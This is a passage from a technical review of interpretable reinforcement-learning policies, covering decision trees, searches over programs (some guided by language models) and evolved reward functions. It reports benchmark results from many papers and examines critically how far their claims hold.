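In the example, the test becomes "is the first input above 0.5?" When the first input is 0 and the second is 3, the answer is no, so the hardened tree always pushes right. The soft tree pushed left 82% of the time on the same inputs.

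These are their average returns. In wildfire tracking, simulated drones try to stay above two spreading fires.

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Tree fitted to recorded actions | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 | 6.6 |

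Hardening the trees barely lowered the score on CartPole but ruined the policy on LunarLander. Soft rule lists lost more reward than the trees on every task except LunarLander. For example, their reward fell from 500 to 414.4 on CartPole and from 11.3 to 0.7 on the StarCraft task.

Silva and colleagues describe their hardened trees as seven times better than the fitted tree on CartPole and three times better on LunarLander. The CartPole figure depends on a weak baseline, since the fitted tree came from plain behaviour cloning, and the tree that Ringer and Tokic fitted for the same task scored 488. The LunarLander figure is a ratio of two negative scores. LunarLander counts as solved at 200 points, and neither tree came close, nor did the soft tree or the network.

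### Hard decisions with soft gradients

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, harden the tree before every action instead of once at the end, so the policy that collects rewards during training is already the one people will read. They call the result an interpretable continuous control tree because it is meant for tasks such as steering, where actions are quantities rather than choices from a list.

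Hard decisions bring back the zero gradient, and a device called the straight-through trick gets around it. The extended version of the paper, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, spells it out:

```
output = hard + soft - frozen(soft)
```

"Frozen" means that the gradient calculation treats the value as a constant. The paper's worked example uses the same test as above, with inputs of 2 and 3. After the test drops the second input, the soft answer is 0.95 and the hard answer is 1. The output is 1 + 0.95 − 0.95 = 1, so the tree follows only the "yes" branch. When training computes how the output would change if the threshold moved, the hard and frozen parts count as constants, so only the slope of the soft part remains.

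The same trick chooses which input the test uses. If two inputs have weights of 2 and 1, their soft shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and their hard shares are 1 and 0. The unused input's weight still receives updates, so it can overtake the other weight, and the test then switches to that input.

A leaf can hold a constant for each control or a formula, which is a weighted sum of some or all of the inputs. The results for LunarLander, in a version with continuous engine power, show how much this matters:

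| Policy | Leaves | Parameters | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tree, formulas with all eight inputs | 8 | 165 | 300.5 |
| Control tree, formulas with two inputs | 8 | 101 | 258.4 |
| Control tree, formulas with one input | 8 | 69 | 190.1 |
| Control tree, constants | 32 | 157 | 192.4 |
| Tree distilled with DAgger, constants | 32 | 126 | 184.7 |
| Soft tree with full formulas, hardened after training | 8 | 165 | −126.6 |
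| Large network | – | 68,610 | 298.5 |
| Small network | – | 222 | 288.7 |

The evidence against hardening at the end is strong. The soft tree with full formulas scored 289.0 before hardening and lost more than 400 points when hardened. A control tree of exactly the same form scored 300.5. In a lane-keeping task, hardening lowered a similar soft tree's score from 470 to about −39,800.

On LunarLander, the control tree scored 300.5 and the distilled tree 184.7, but the two methods are much closer when both trees have only constants in their leaves. The tree that scored 300.5 has two eight-input formulas in each leaf, which hold 144 of its 165 parameters. With constants instead, the control tree scored 192.4, and its 7.7-point lead is smaller than either score's standard error. (The constant-leaf control tree and the distilled tree both have 32 leaves. Their parameter counts differ because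 Paleja and colleagues count three numbers per test for their own trees and two for distilled ones.) Across the six tasks, control trees with constants beat trees distilled with DAgger on three and lost on three. On a figure-eight traffic circuit, the distilled tree outscored the large network, by 1,114 to 1,104. The advantage on LunarLander therefore seems to come from the formulas in the leaves, which distillation could have used too.

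The saving in parameters also looks smaller when compared with the small network, which scored 288.7 with 222 parameters. Paleja and colleagues report that their method beat neural networks by up to 33% in multi-lane traffic, but that figure matches its margin over the average of three network sizes, and the best of the three was only about 3% behind.

One branch of a LunarLander tree with single-input formulas reads as follows:

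```
if the left leg is off the ground
   and horizontal_speed > -0.07 and rotation_speed > 0:
       main engine = 2.1*tilt + 0.2
       side engine = 9.8*tilt - 0.5
```

Anyone can work out the engine commands from this. It is less clear why the main engine, which slows the descent, should depend on tilt and ignore both height and falling speed. Videau's two-line evolved formula for the same craft used height and falling speed, and scored 262. The experiments were separate, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but gradient training has no obvious lead over evolution here among policies this short. (The 2023 paper adds a study with 34 users and an argument that software can check these trees in linear time.)

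### SYMPOL

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) use the straight-through trick to train simpler trees that test one input at a time and have no formulas in their leaves. Their method, SYMPOL, is on-policy, meaning it learns only from episodes just generated by the current policy.

On-policy training is difficult with trees because a change to the top test can send many states down a different branch, which alters both the policy and the data it learns from next. SYMPOL therefore increases the number of steps it collects between updates, reaching 128 times the initial number by the end of training, and bases each update on larger batches. It also keeps shrinking the parameters that determine which input a test uses and which action a leaf takes, so that training can still change these choices later.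 A neural network is the critic during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions.

Marton and colleagues define information loss as the drop in return between the policy that training produced and the tree that people read. They measure it with Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the typical spread of the results. Anything above 0.8 counts as large. Averaged over five control tasks, the values were:

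- −0.019 for SYMPOL
- 2.527 for distilled trees of depth 8, and 3.449 for depth 5
- 3.126 for soft trees hardened after training

SYMPOL's figure is not really a finding. The tree that people read is the tree that training produced, so the loss is zero by design, and any difference must come from something else, such as luck in the test episodes. The average also hides differences that cancel out, from −1.035 on Mountain Car to 0.468 on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. The values for the other methods are more informative, and the returns behind them more so:

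| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | −221 | 241 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 94 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −1,343 | −191 |

A tree that loses no information can still be a poor policy. On LunarLander, SYMPOL beat the other trees but scored almost 300 points lower than the neural network. Distillation did about as well as SYMPOL on Acrobot and Mountain Car, but with much bigger trees. SYMPOL's trees averaged 51 nodes after pruning, compared with 292 for the distilled trees of depth 8. SYMPOL trained for a million steps in under 30 seconds.

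SYMPOL's tree for Mountain Car mostly pushes the car the way it is already moving, the same rule that evolution found as a single symbol. Another tree controlled an agent in a small grid world, where it had to get past some lava to a goal that was always in the top right-hand corner. Marton and colleagues saw from the tree that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava, but not to seek the goal itself. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they expected. After they retrained it with random positions, it solved the new layouts. This is a good example of predicting a failure by reading a policy, although Marton and colleagues had designed the method and chose an environment made to expose this fault.

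### Acting with one function and learning with another

The straight-through trick uses one function to choose actions and another to supply gradients. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) argue in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* that this mismatch misdirects training. In one experiment, they copied a tree, changed only the weights of its top test, and tried to recover the original weights. Straight-through training settled on the wrong ones. In another, only 8 of the 32 leaves in a tree trained this way handled more than 180 samples each, compared with 20 for their alternative. Both experiments involved predicting numbers from fixed data, so they don't show how much the mismatch hurts an agent.

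When the agent chooses from a list of actions, DTSemNet rewrites a hard oblique tree as a neural network that always picks the same action as the tree. Ordinary gradient descent can train this network without any substitution. For continuous actions, training starts by blending several of the best-matching leaves and gradually reduces the number of leaves blended to one.

Panda and colleagues report that DTSemNet matched neural networks on tasks with up to 10 actions and 32 inputs, and clearly beat other trees. It also performed better in continuous control, though they say the choice of architecture matters less there. However, its trees are harder to read, since a single oblique test on 32 inputs can contain 33 numbers.

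### Programs with an unknown structure

These methods start from a full tree of fixed depth and adjust the numbers in it. Gradient descent helps less when the program's structure also has to be found, because adding or removing an "if" can't be done in small steps. ProRL, the method in *Scheduling That Speaks*, searches without gradients, using two loops. The outer loop randomly changes the program's structure. For each new structure, the inner loop tunes the constants by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the constants affect the return and uses it to choose which values to try next.

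The task is job-shop scheduling, in which every job needs a series of operations on particular machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. At each step, the program picks one of five rules of thumb that factories already use. With names in place of the abbreviations, the printed example is:

```
if  1.00 + 0.79*load_gap - 0.84*free_machines + 1.20*free_operations
         - 0.84*job_gap - 1.84*operation_gap > 0:
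    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*load_gap + 1.66*free_machines + 1.35*free_operations
         - 1.98*job_gap + 1.46*operation_gap > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the job with the shortest next operation
```

The three "gap" inputs measure how much the machines differ in load, the jobs in remaining time and the operations in length. If all five inputs are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program favours the job with the most work. If operation_gap rises to 0.8, the first sum falls to −0.317 and the second is 0.453, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations left.

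On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, ProRL's schedules were 9.1% longer than the best known, compared with 17.0% for a neural policy choosing among the same rules. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the figures were 1.0% and 7.1%. A conventional solver with an hour per problem came within 0.02% on the smaller problems and 3.9% on the larger ones. But ProRL trained a new program for every problem, which took about 22 minutes on average, so these results don't show whether a program would work on problems it wasn't trained on.

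According to *Scheduling That Speaks*, deeper programs can perform better, but large ones are hard to understand. The claim about performance rests on a theorem that bounds how much return the best program of depth d can lose. The bound is proportional to c^d, where c is below 1 and measures how much each condition shrinks the range of states it covers. If c were 0.5, each extra level would halve the bound. With five inputs, though, halving a cube of states along one axis shortens its longest diagonal by only 8%, so c may be close to 1 and the bound may fall slowly.

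The claim about readability rests on judgement, because the experiments did not test how well people read programs of different depths. They capped the depth at 4, following earlier work on programmatic policies. A program of that depth can have 15 conditions with six constants each, or 90 constants in all, whereas the printed example has 12.

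## Using learned models to propose programs

Genetic programming and ProRL's outer loop change a program's structure at random, and most such changes make it worse. A model trained on many programs can make better guesses. It may be a small network trained only on programs in the policy's language, or a large language model trained on much of the code on the internet.

### LEAPS and the space of programs

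LEAPS, the method with which Trivedi and colleagues found the staircase program for the robot Karel, uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a program into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the decoder turns the vector back into a program. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random Karel programs without reference to any task. They trained the autoencoder on 35,000 of them with three goals:

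- The decoded program should have the same text as the original.
- It should also behave the same. The score is the share of steps before the two programs' actions first differ. If one program moves, moves, turns left and moves, and the other moves, moves, turns right and moves, the score is 2/4.
- A third network, which gets only the vector and the robot's surroundings, should be able to predict the program's actions.

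The last two goals are meant to place programs that behave alike close together in the space of possible vectors, called the latent space. LEAPS searches this space instead of editing programs. It decodes a batch of random vectors into programs, runs them on the task, averages the vectors of the best ones, and draws the next batch around that average. The autoencoder needs training only once for all tasks in the language.

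Carvalho and colleagues tested whether the map was necessary by searching the programs directly with hill climbing, a very simple search method. It starts with a random program and creates 250 variants, each by replacing a random part with code generated from the grammar. If a variant gets more reward, the search continues from that variant. Otherwise, it starts again with a new random program, up to a limit of a million programs. They also tried beam search, a better way to search the latent space that keeps several good vectors instead of averaging them.

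| Task | Neural network | LEAPS | Beam search in latent space | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Find the way through a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean a house | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest every square | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
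| DoorKey | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| One Stroke (visit each square once) | – | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder (put a marker on every square) | – | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake (collect markers, avoid own tail) | – | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing on programs matched or beat every other method on every task. But beam search in the latent space solved all six of the original tasks, so LEAPS's low scores there seem to come from its search method rather than its latent space. The evidence against the latent space comes mostly from DoorKey and Snake. DoorKey gives a reward of 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal behind the door. All the latent searches got stuck at 0.5, although Carvalho and colleagues found that the latent space contains better programs.

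They compared the two spaces by running the same hill climbing in both from 10,000 starting points. Searching the programs directly was always at least as likely to reach a given return, and often much more likely. They also measured how similarly neighbouring programs behave, which the autoencoder's training was meant to improve. The values were comparable in both spaces, even though the grammar requires no training.

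Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, trained a transformer on Trivedi and colleagues' 50,000 programs to write Karel programs one grammar rule at a time. It tried between 28 and 63 different programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for LEAPS, and achieved similar returns. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because this kind of transformer learns from examples labelled with their returns. If those labels came from running the 50,000 programs on each task, those runs should be counted too. Krishnan and colleagues did not compare their method with hill climbing, and the transformer's return of 0.23 on the house-cleaning task is far from solving it.

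### Letting a language model write the changes

Hill climbing may solve these tasks, but it can take hundreds of thousands of programs to do so. A language model can propose changes with a purpose, such as braking earlier when a craft is near the ground. The usual loop is:

1. Describe the task, the inputs and the actions, and ask the model for several programs.
2. Run each program for some episodes and record its return.
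3. Put a few of the best programs in a new prompt with their scores and, in some methods, details of what went wrong.
4. Ask for a new program that fixes a fault, combines two programs or tries a different strategy.
5. Run the new program, keep it if it is good enough, and return to step 3.

The language model is used only during the search. The finished program chooses actions by itself, so it can run on a cheap processor and people can read all of it.

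Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, used only the first two steps and left the rest to hill climbing on Karel programs. Their model, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, often made grammar mistakes in Karel, so they asked it for Python first and then for a translation into Karel. On Snake, this raised the share of valid programs from 30% to 99%. The hill climbing starts with 32 variants per step, because the answer may be close to the model's program, and gradually increases the number to 2,048.

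In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was good at outlining programs, but random search was better at working out the details. On DoorKey, the model's programs had the right two stages but navigated badly. Hill climbing from these programs fixed the navigation within about 500,000 programs, but when started from random programs it had not solved the task after a million. Liu and colleagues also had the model revise its own programs for five rounds of 32 programs each, with rewards or records of the robot's actions as feedback. The returns stopped improving after two rounds.

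### Lunar Lander and Car Racing

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, used the whole loop to land the spacecraft in LunarLander. The language model was GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. They compared three ways of writing the prompt, each with about 45 calls to the model and five runs:

- FunSearch, which Google DeepMind first used on mathematical problems, shows the model programs in order from worse to better and asks it to continue. The average return was 9.
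- EoH has separate prompts for exploring, combining and adjusting programs. The average return was 6.
- EvoEngineer adds statistics about the episodes, a description of the failures and hints about the task. The average return was 67.

The richer feedback seems to help, though the standard deviations are between 34 and 56, and the hints may account for much of the improvement.

EvoEngineer used about 200 calls to produce a 59-line program with an average return of 144. A neural network trained with PPO on a similar number of steps averaged 214. Guo and colleagues emphasise that the program succeeded in 70% of episodes and the network in 60%, counting a return of at least 200 as a success. They scored programs on ten episodes, so if the success rates come from tests of that size, the difference is a single episode. The 144 has no standard deviation because it comes from one program, the best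 one. Videau's two-line formula, which ordinary genetic programming found without a language model, averaged 262 on a version of the same task.

In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) also gave the language model images. Their method, MLES, stores each program with its score, a short written "thought" about the strategy, and images of what the agent did. MLES uses two kinds of prompt to request new strategies, and two that include the images to have the model correct a fault or adjust the constants. Each run made 2,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini (July 2024). In Lunar Lander, a score above 1 means the agent landed safely in every episode, and in Car Racing, a score of 100 means it completed every track.

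| Policy | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| EoH, the same search without images | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |

The images made a big difference in Car Racing, and MLES roughly matched PPO. Every method had the same number of episodes, but MLES and EoH began from a supplied program while PPO began from random weights. The supplied program mattered a lot in Lunar Lander. Without it, MLES reached only 0.667, hardly better than that program's own score.

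When a new program fails, it is hard to tell whether the model misread the images or wrote bad code. *REFLEX* (2026), a successor to MLES, therefore has the model diagnose the failure and write the code in separate steps. It also saves pieces of code that raised the score, such as a rule for braking near the ground, for use in later runs.

Language models are also weak at choosing constants. Guo and colleagues' program has many round thresholds, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which are unlikely to be the best values. *Code to Control* (2026) chooses constants with a numerical search, which perturbs the program's parameters at random and learns from the rewards.

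### Longer and less familiar tasks

*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on two tasks with many dependent steps. In the first, a simulated robot arm must solve the Tower of Hanoi with four cubes, which takes at least 15 moves. In the second, a household robot must put an apple in a microwave, switch it on, and put bread in a fridge.

A simple record of success or failure would be useless at first, because every early program fails. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore have the language model write the scoring program as well. It proposes eight scoring programs at a time, picks one by majority vote over ten judgements, and improves it for five rounds. The chosen scorer then stays fixed, and a search for the policy begins. In each of five generations, the language model writes 24 programs:

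- ten small edits in sequence, with a list of edits that have already failed
- ten larger changes to the best program so far
- four combinations of the best small edit and the best larger change

This comes to 120 policy programs per run, each tested for ten episodes. The baselines, Eureka and REvolve, were designed to evolve reward functions, so Sygkounas and colleagues adapted them to evolve policies with the same scorer, language model and number of programs. These are the average success rates over three runs:

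| Method | Tower of Hanoi | Household task | Household task, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMENTO | 97% | 100% | 78% |
| REvolve | 53% | 40% | 8% |
| Eureka | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of 24 first attempts | 0% | 0% | not tested |

After some adjustment of its constants, the best Hanoi program also solved the puzzle with a physical arm in nine of ten trials.

When Sygkounas and colleagues used the language model's first scoring program without improving it, success fell to zero on both tasks. Much of the gain seems to come from better feedback, as with EvoEngineer's richer prompts. Success also fell to zero when they replaced the four combinations among the 24 programs with more edits and larger changes. It's surprising that replacing so few programs had such a large effect, and three runs per task are limited evidence for it.

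*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), however, found that at least one of two simple methods matched or beat purpose-built evolutionary methods in every setting when budgets were equal. One simple method samples many independent programs and keeps the best, and the other shows the model some of its earlier working programs and asks for more. The paper also showed that knowledge written into the prompts can make one method look more efficient than another.

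A study of hot steel rolling suggests that feedback from earlier programs matters, even if elaborate ways of combining those programs may not. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write controllers that choose how hard to press a steel slab on each pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll. They ran 52 searches, totaling 730 iterations. Half of the searches found their best program by the fourth iteration, but independent first attempts fell clearly behind iterative search as the budget grew. Restarting the search every 10 to 20 iterations used the budget best.

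The best controller scored 55.5, against 41.0 for three simple rules that Siboni and colleagues wrote by hand. Only one of the 52 searches found it. Many of the searches were short, and the median search had a best score of 30.4. In 81 test cases, the best controller exceeded the equipment's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the rules.

### Programs as models of behaviour

The same loop can search for a program that describes an agent instead of controlling one. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to study repeated rock-paper-scissors. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models evolve programs. In each game of 300 rounds, a person or a language model played one of 15 bots with predictable habits. The data cover 411 people and four language models, including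 Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

Each candidate program takes the previous moves and predicts the player's next one. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the program, and gradient descent fits its constants to the data. AlphaEvolve then scores it on two things, how well it predicts moves in games that were not used for fitting, and its Halstead effort, an old software measure of how hard code is to understand. The standard formula is:

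```
volume     = total symbols * log2(distinct symbols)
difficulty = (distinct operators / 2) * (total operands / distinct operands)
effort     = volume * difficulty
```

Operands are the inputs and constants. The CartPole formula "angle + spin" has a volume of 4.8 and a difficulty of 0.5, which multiply to an effort of 2.4. Adding two symbols to make "8 × angle + spin" raises the volume to 11.6 and the difficulty to 1, so the effort is about five times as high. Many rock-paper-scissors programs predicted almost equally well, and Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one within 0.005 of the best prediction score.

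The chosen programs for people and for the stronger language models all estimate the value of each move and predict what the opponent will do. They differ in how they track the opponent's moves. The program for people keeps three counts, one for how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs keep separate counts for each previous move, nine in total, and the GPT-5.1 program keeps 27. These three language models also beat the bots more often than people did. AlphaEvolve's most accurate programs predicted people's moves about as well as a recurrent neural network did, and predicted the moves of the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 better than the network did.

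Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses and do not claim that players choose their moves this way. This caution is necessary because Rudin's objection to explanations that are separate from the real decision-maker applies in full. The human program also describes an average over hundreds of people. If some of them tracked the opponent's sequences and others did not, a single simple program might still fit the pooled data best.

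### Names, comments and length

Language models write symbolic policies as ordinary Python with named variables, labelled phases and comments, whereas earlier searches produced formulas over numbered inputs. Hu and colleagues showed their programs to 20 graduate students with a computer science background, who said they could understand the code and that the comments were particularly helpful. Halstead effort does not measure this kind of readability, so it gives "a + b" the same score as "angle + spin".

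Comments can also mislead. Guo and colleagues print a simplified part of their best LunarLander program. With words in place of its abbreviations, two of the rules for medium height are:

```
if x > 0.1 and horizontal_speed > 0.15:
    fire right engine     # correct rightward drift
if tilt > 0.05:
    fire right engine     # attitude correction
```

A positive tilt means that the craft leans left. In this simulator, the right engine straightens it by turning it clockwise, but also pushes it to the right. The second comment is correct, but the first is wrong, because firing the right engine makes a craft that is already drifting right drift faster. Firing the left engine would slow it down. Videau's formula for the side engine handles this correctly, because it gives tilt and sideways position opposite signs. Conditions in the full program may limit the effect of the error, but someone who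 skims the comments will believe that the policy corrects its drift.

The search could not catch this because it scores what a program does, and comments don't affect that. A comment can also become wrong when a later edit changes the line beside it. Asking another language model to explain the program, as *Scheduling That Speaks* does with ChatGPT-4.1, gives readers another description that may be mistaken, though they can check it against the code.

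The Karel searches and Hein and colleagues' evolved formulas had size limits, but Guo and colleagues set none for their Python programs. They say that the longer search shortened their program from 80 lines to 59, but their results table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search. If the table is right, the program grew.

### Knowledge or search

A language model may do well on a familiar benchmark because it has already learned the solution. Gymnasium's source file for LunarLander includes a hand-written controller that lands the craft, and any model trained on public code has probably seen it. GPT-4o evidently did not just copy that controller, which, unlike GPT-4o's program, fires the left engine when the craft drifts right. But general knowledge about landing, such as the need to brake before reaching the ground, would still give GPT-4o a large advantage over a randomly initialised network.

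Scores before any search give some idea of how much of the solution comes from the model alone. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 Turbo's best first attempts scored 1.00 on the stairs, four corners and adding markers tasks, so search could not improve them, but they scored 0.09 on Snake. Liu and colleagues checked the model for memorised solutions and concluded that leakage did not explain their results. They also invented two Karel tasks, and starting the search from the model's programs still beat plain hill climbing on both.

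In MEMENTO, by contrast, none of the 24 first attempts by a much newer model succeeded. The order of moves in the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so the early programs did not fail for lack of knowledge about the puzzle. The evolved program checks its grip, recalculates positions after each move and retries failed placements. These details came from running programs and correcting them.

A model's prior knowledge can also narrow the search. Siboni and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to conventional steel-rolling strategies, a pattern they call "mode collapse to familiar architectures".

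Newer language models can need much less search to find good programs. When Hu and colleagues ran MLES without a starting program, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, raised the Lunar Lander score from 0.667 to 1.013. GPT-5-mini took 258 calls to match the score GPT-4o-mini reached in 2,000. Results from 2024 models are therefore a poor guide to how much search a current model needs.

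Zhang, Cui and colleagues went furthest in replacing search with knowledge in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* In November 2026, they had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, read each environment's source code and write a policy for it. The tasks included StarCraft team battles, grid worlds and simulated physics. The policies matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience, and some tasks needed no trial runs. This works where the rules of the world exist as code, as they do in a simulator but not in a factory or on a road. The source files for environments like LunarLander include a ready-made controller, which has to be removed for a fair test.

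Zhang and colleagues also had the agent write policies without the source code, and found that access to the code helped. But both versions of the agent start with whatever GPT-6 Astra learned about these benchmarks in training, so the comparison measures only how much reading the rules helps. Measuring how much the agent relies on memory would require tasks invented after the model was trained.

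## Evolving or generating a symbolic reward function

The searches in the last four sections mostly took the task's reward as given. Researchers can also use evolution and language models to search for a better reward, and then usually train an ordinary neural network on it. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRACE* that one advantage of working on the reward is that it is often far simpler to write than a policy that maximises it. In the valley task, for example, the reward is just −1 per step, while a good policy has to rock back and forth.

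### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

A sparse reward gives the agent feedback only at rare moments, such as when a robot arm gets a peg into a hole. A dense reward gives useful feedback at most steps, such as when the arm moves the peg closer to the hole. Agents usually learn faster from dense rewards, but the extra rewards can change which policy is best.

Suppose a robot has 100 steps to reach a goal ten steps away, and reaching it gives 10 points and ends the episode. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal. The robot now gets 20 points for walking straight there. But if it first steps forwards and back for 90 steps, it gets 45 points and still has time to walk to the goal for another 20, so the best policy under the new reward is to delay reaching the goal.

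Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, avoids this. The engineer gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. The bonus for a step is the change in potential:

```
bonus = γ * Φ(next state) - Φ(current state)
```

Here γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let the potential be the number of steps the robot has advanced, and let γ be 1. A step forwards then earns 1 point and a step back loses 1, so dawdling earns nothing. On any route, the bonuses add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, however many detours the robot makes. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy that is best with such a bonus is also best without it. (If episodes end, the potential has to be the same at every ending, usually zero. Otherwise the robot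 might prefer an ending just for its potential.)

The proof concerns only the best policy. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy, and a misleading potential can slow learning down.

### Evolved rewards in small grid worlds

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) looked for rewards that change the problem. He argued that shaping bonuses can be "learned away", whereas a new reward can define an easier problem with a closely related solution.

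His test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. If the reward is this fitness, the agent gets no reward for drinking, although it has to drink before it can eat.

Niekum evolved reward programs with PushGP, a genetic programming system. Given only the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a better reward function than an earlier exhaustive search, because that search could try only a coarse set of values. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the reward function slightly. Adding two or four random, irrelevant inputs barely slowed the search.

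Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, added evolved programs to the usual reward of a Q-learning agent. The gains were slight when the environment stayed the same, and larger when it changed or when the agent's life was short. An agent with a long life in a stable environment presumably has time to learn from the usual reward alone.

Sheikh and colleagues introduced evolved reward formulas for deep reinforcement learning in 2020. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had used symbolic regression (a search for formulas) to optimise the reward of a reinforcement learning algorithm, but Niekum had done essentially that ten years earlier. Elsewhere they limit the claim to deep reinforcement learning, which is compatible with Niekum's work. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) traces the history from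 exhaustive search to genetic programming. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the PushGP search and the 2020 formulas side by side.

### LISR: evolving rewards and policies together

Sheikh and colleagues call their method LISR, for Learned Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards. It has two populations of neural policies, 50 policies in total. One population evolves by selection, crossover and mutation of the network weights. In the other, each policy has its own reward formula and trains on that formula by gradient descent. A generation works like this:

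1. Each evolved policy plays an episode, and its steps go into a shared store, the replay buffer.
2. LISR keeps the evolved policies with the highest returns and replaces the rest with their offspring.
3. Each reward-trained learner draws steps from the buffer, including steps by other policies. It scores them with its own formula and updates its network.
4. The learners play an episode each. LISR ranks them by return, keeps the formulas of the best ones, and makes new formulas by crossover and mutation.

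The search uses the task's own reward only as a total for each whole episode, even when the task provides a dense reward. This total also gives some protection against bad formulas, because a policy that learns to waste time under a formula gets a low return, and that formula is then unlikely to survive.

Sheikh and colleagues limit the formulas to three "operational layers". The formula they print has ten operations nested inside one another, so a layer must contain several operations.

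They compared LISR with each of its two parts and with Curiosity. The Curiosity agents get the task's dense reward plus a bonus from a neural network for reaching situations they can't yet predict. The first four tasks in the table use simulated robots from the MuJoCo suite.

| Task | LISR | Evolved policies alone | Symbolic rewards alone | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper | Best | Learn, but well behind | Fail | Fails |
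| Swimmer | Solves it | Solve it slightly sooner | Fail | Fails |
| PixelCopter | Best | Behind | Reach the maximum | Far behind |
| Catcher | Joint best | Behind | Reach the maximum | Joint best |
| LunarLander, Amidar | Best | Behind | Behind | Far behind |

The "maximum" entries follow the paper's text. According to a figure caption, however, symbolic rewards alone solved the Atari tasks (the paper's term for LunarLander and Amidar).

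LISR's win over Curiosity on the robot tasks is weak evidence for LISR. The Curiosity agents trained with SAC, an algorithm that usually does well on these tasks when given their dense rewards, and Sheikh and colleagues say that SAC needs less experience than LISR. The Curiosity agents had those dense rewards and still failed completely, which suggests poor tuning or a curiosity bonus that outweighed the task reward. Plain SAC would have been a better comparison.

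They also tested LISR on short scenarios from a football simulator and compared it with published results for IMPALA, a standard method that used the dense rewards. Both methods learned to score in an empty goal within five million steps. With three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, IMPALA did better, but LISR was competitive.

Sheikh and colleagues credit the evolved formulas with LISR's improvement over evolution alone, because the learners trained on those formulas are the main difference between the two methods. Both methods used 50 policies, so LISR's advantage did not come from having more of them. But the learners also use gradient descent, which could explain some of the improvement. Separating the two effects would require a control group trained on random formulas that never evolved.

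Much of LISR's success on the simulated robots also came from the evolved policies. Learners with symbolic rewards failed there on their own, and LISR worked only when the buffer also held the evolved policies' experience. PixelCopter and Catcher provide better evidence that the formulas work. Even there, LISR selects the policy with the highest return from a population, so some of the success may come from that selection.

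### What the PixelCopter reward computes

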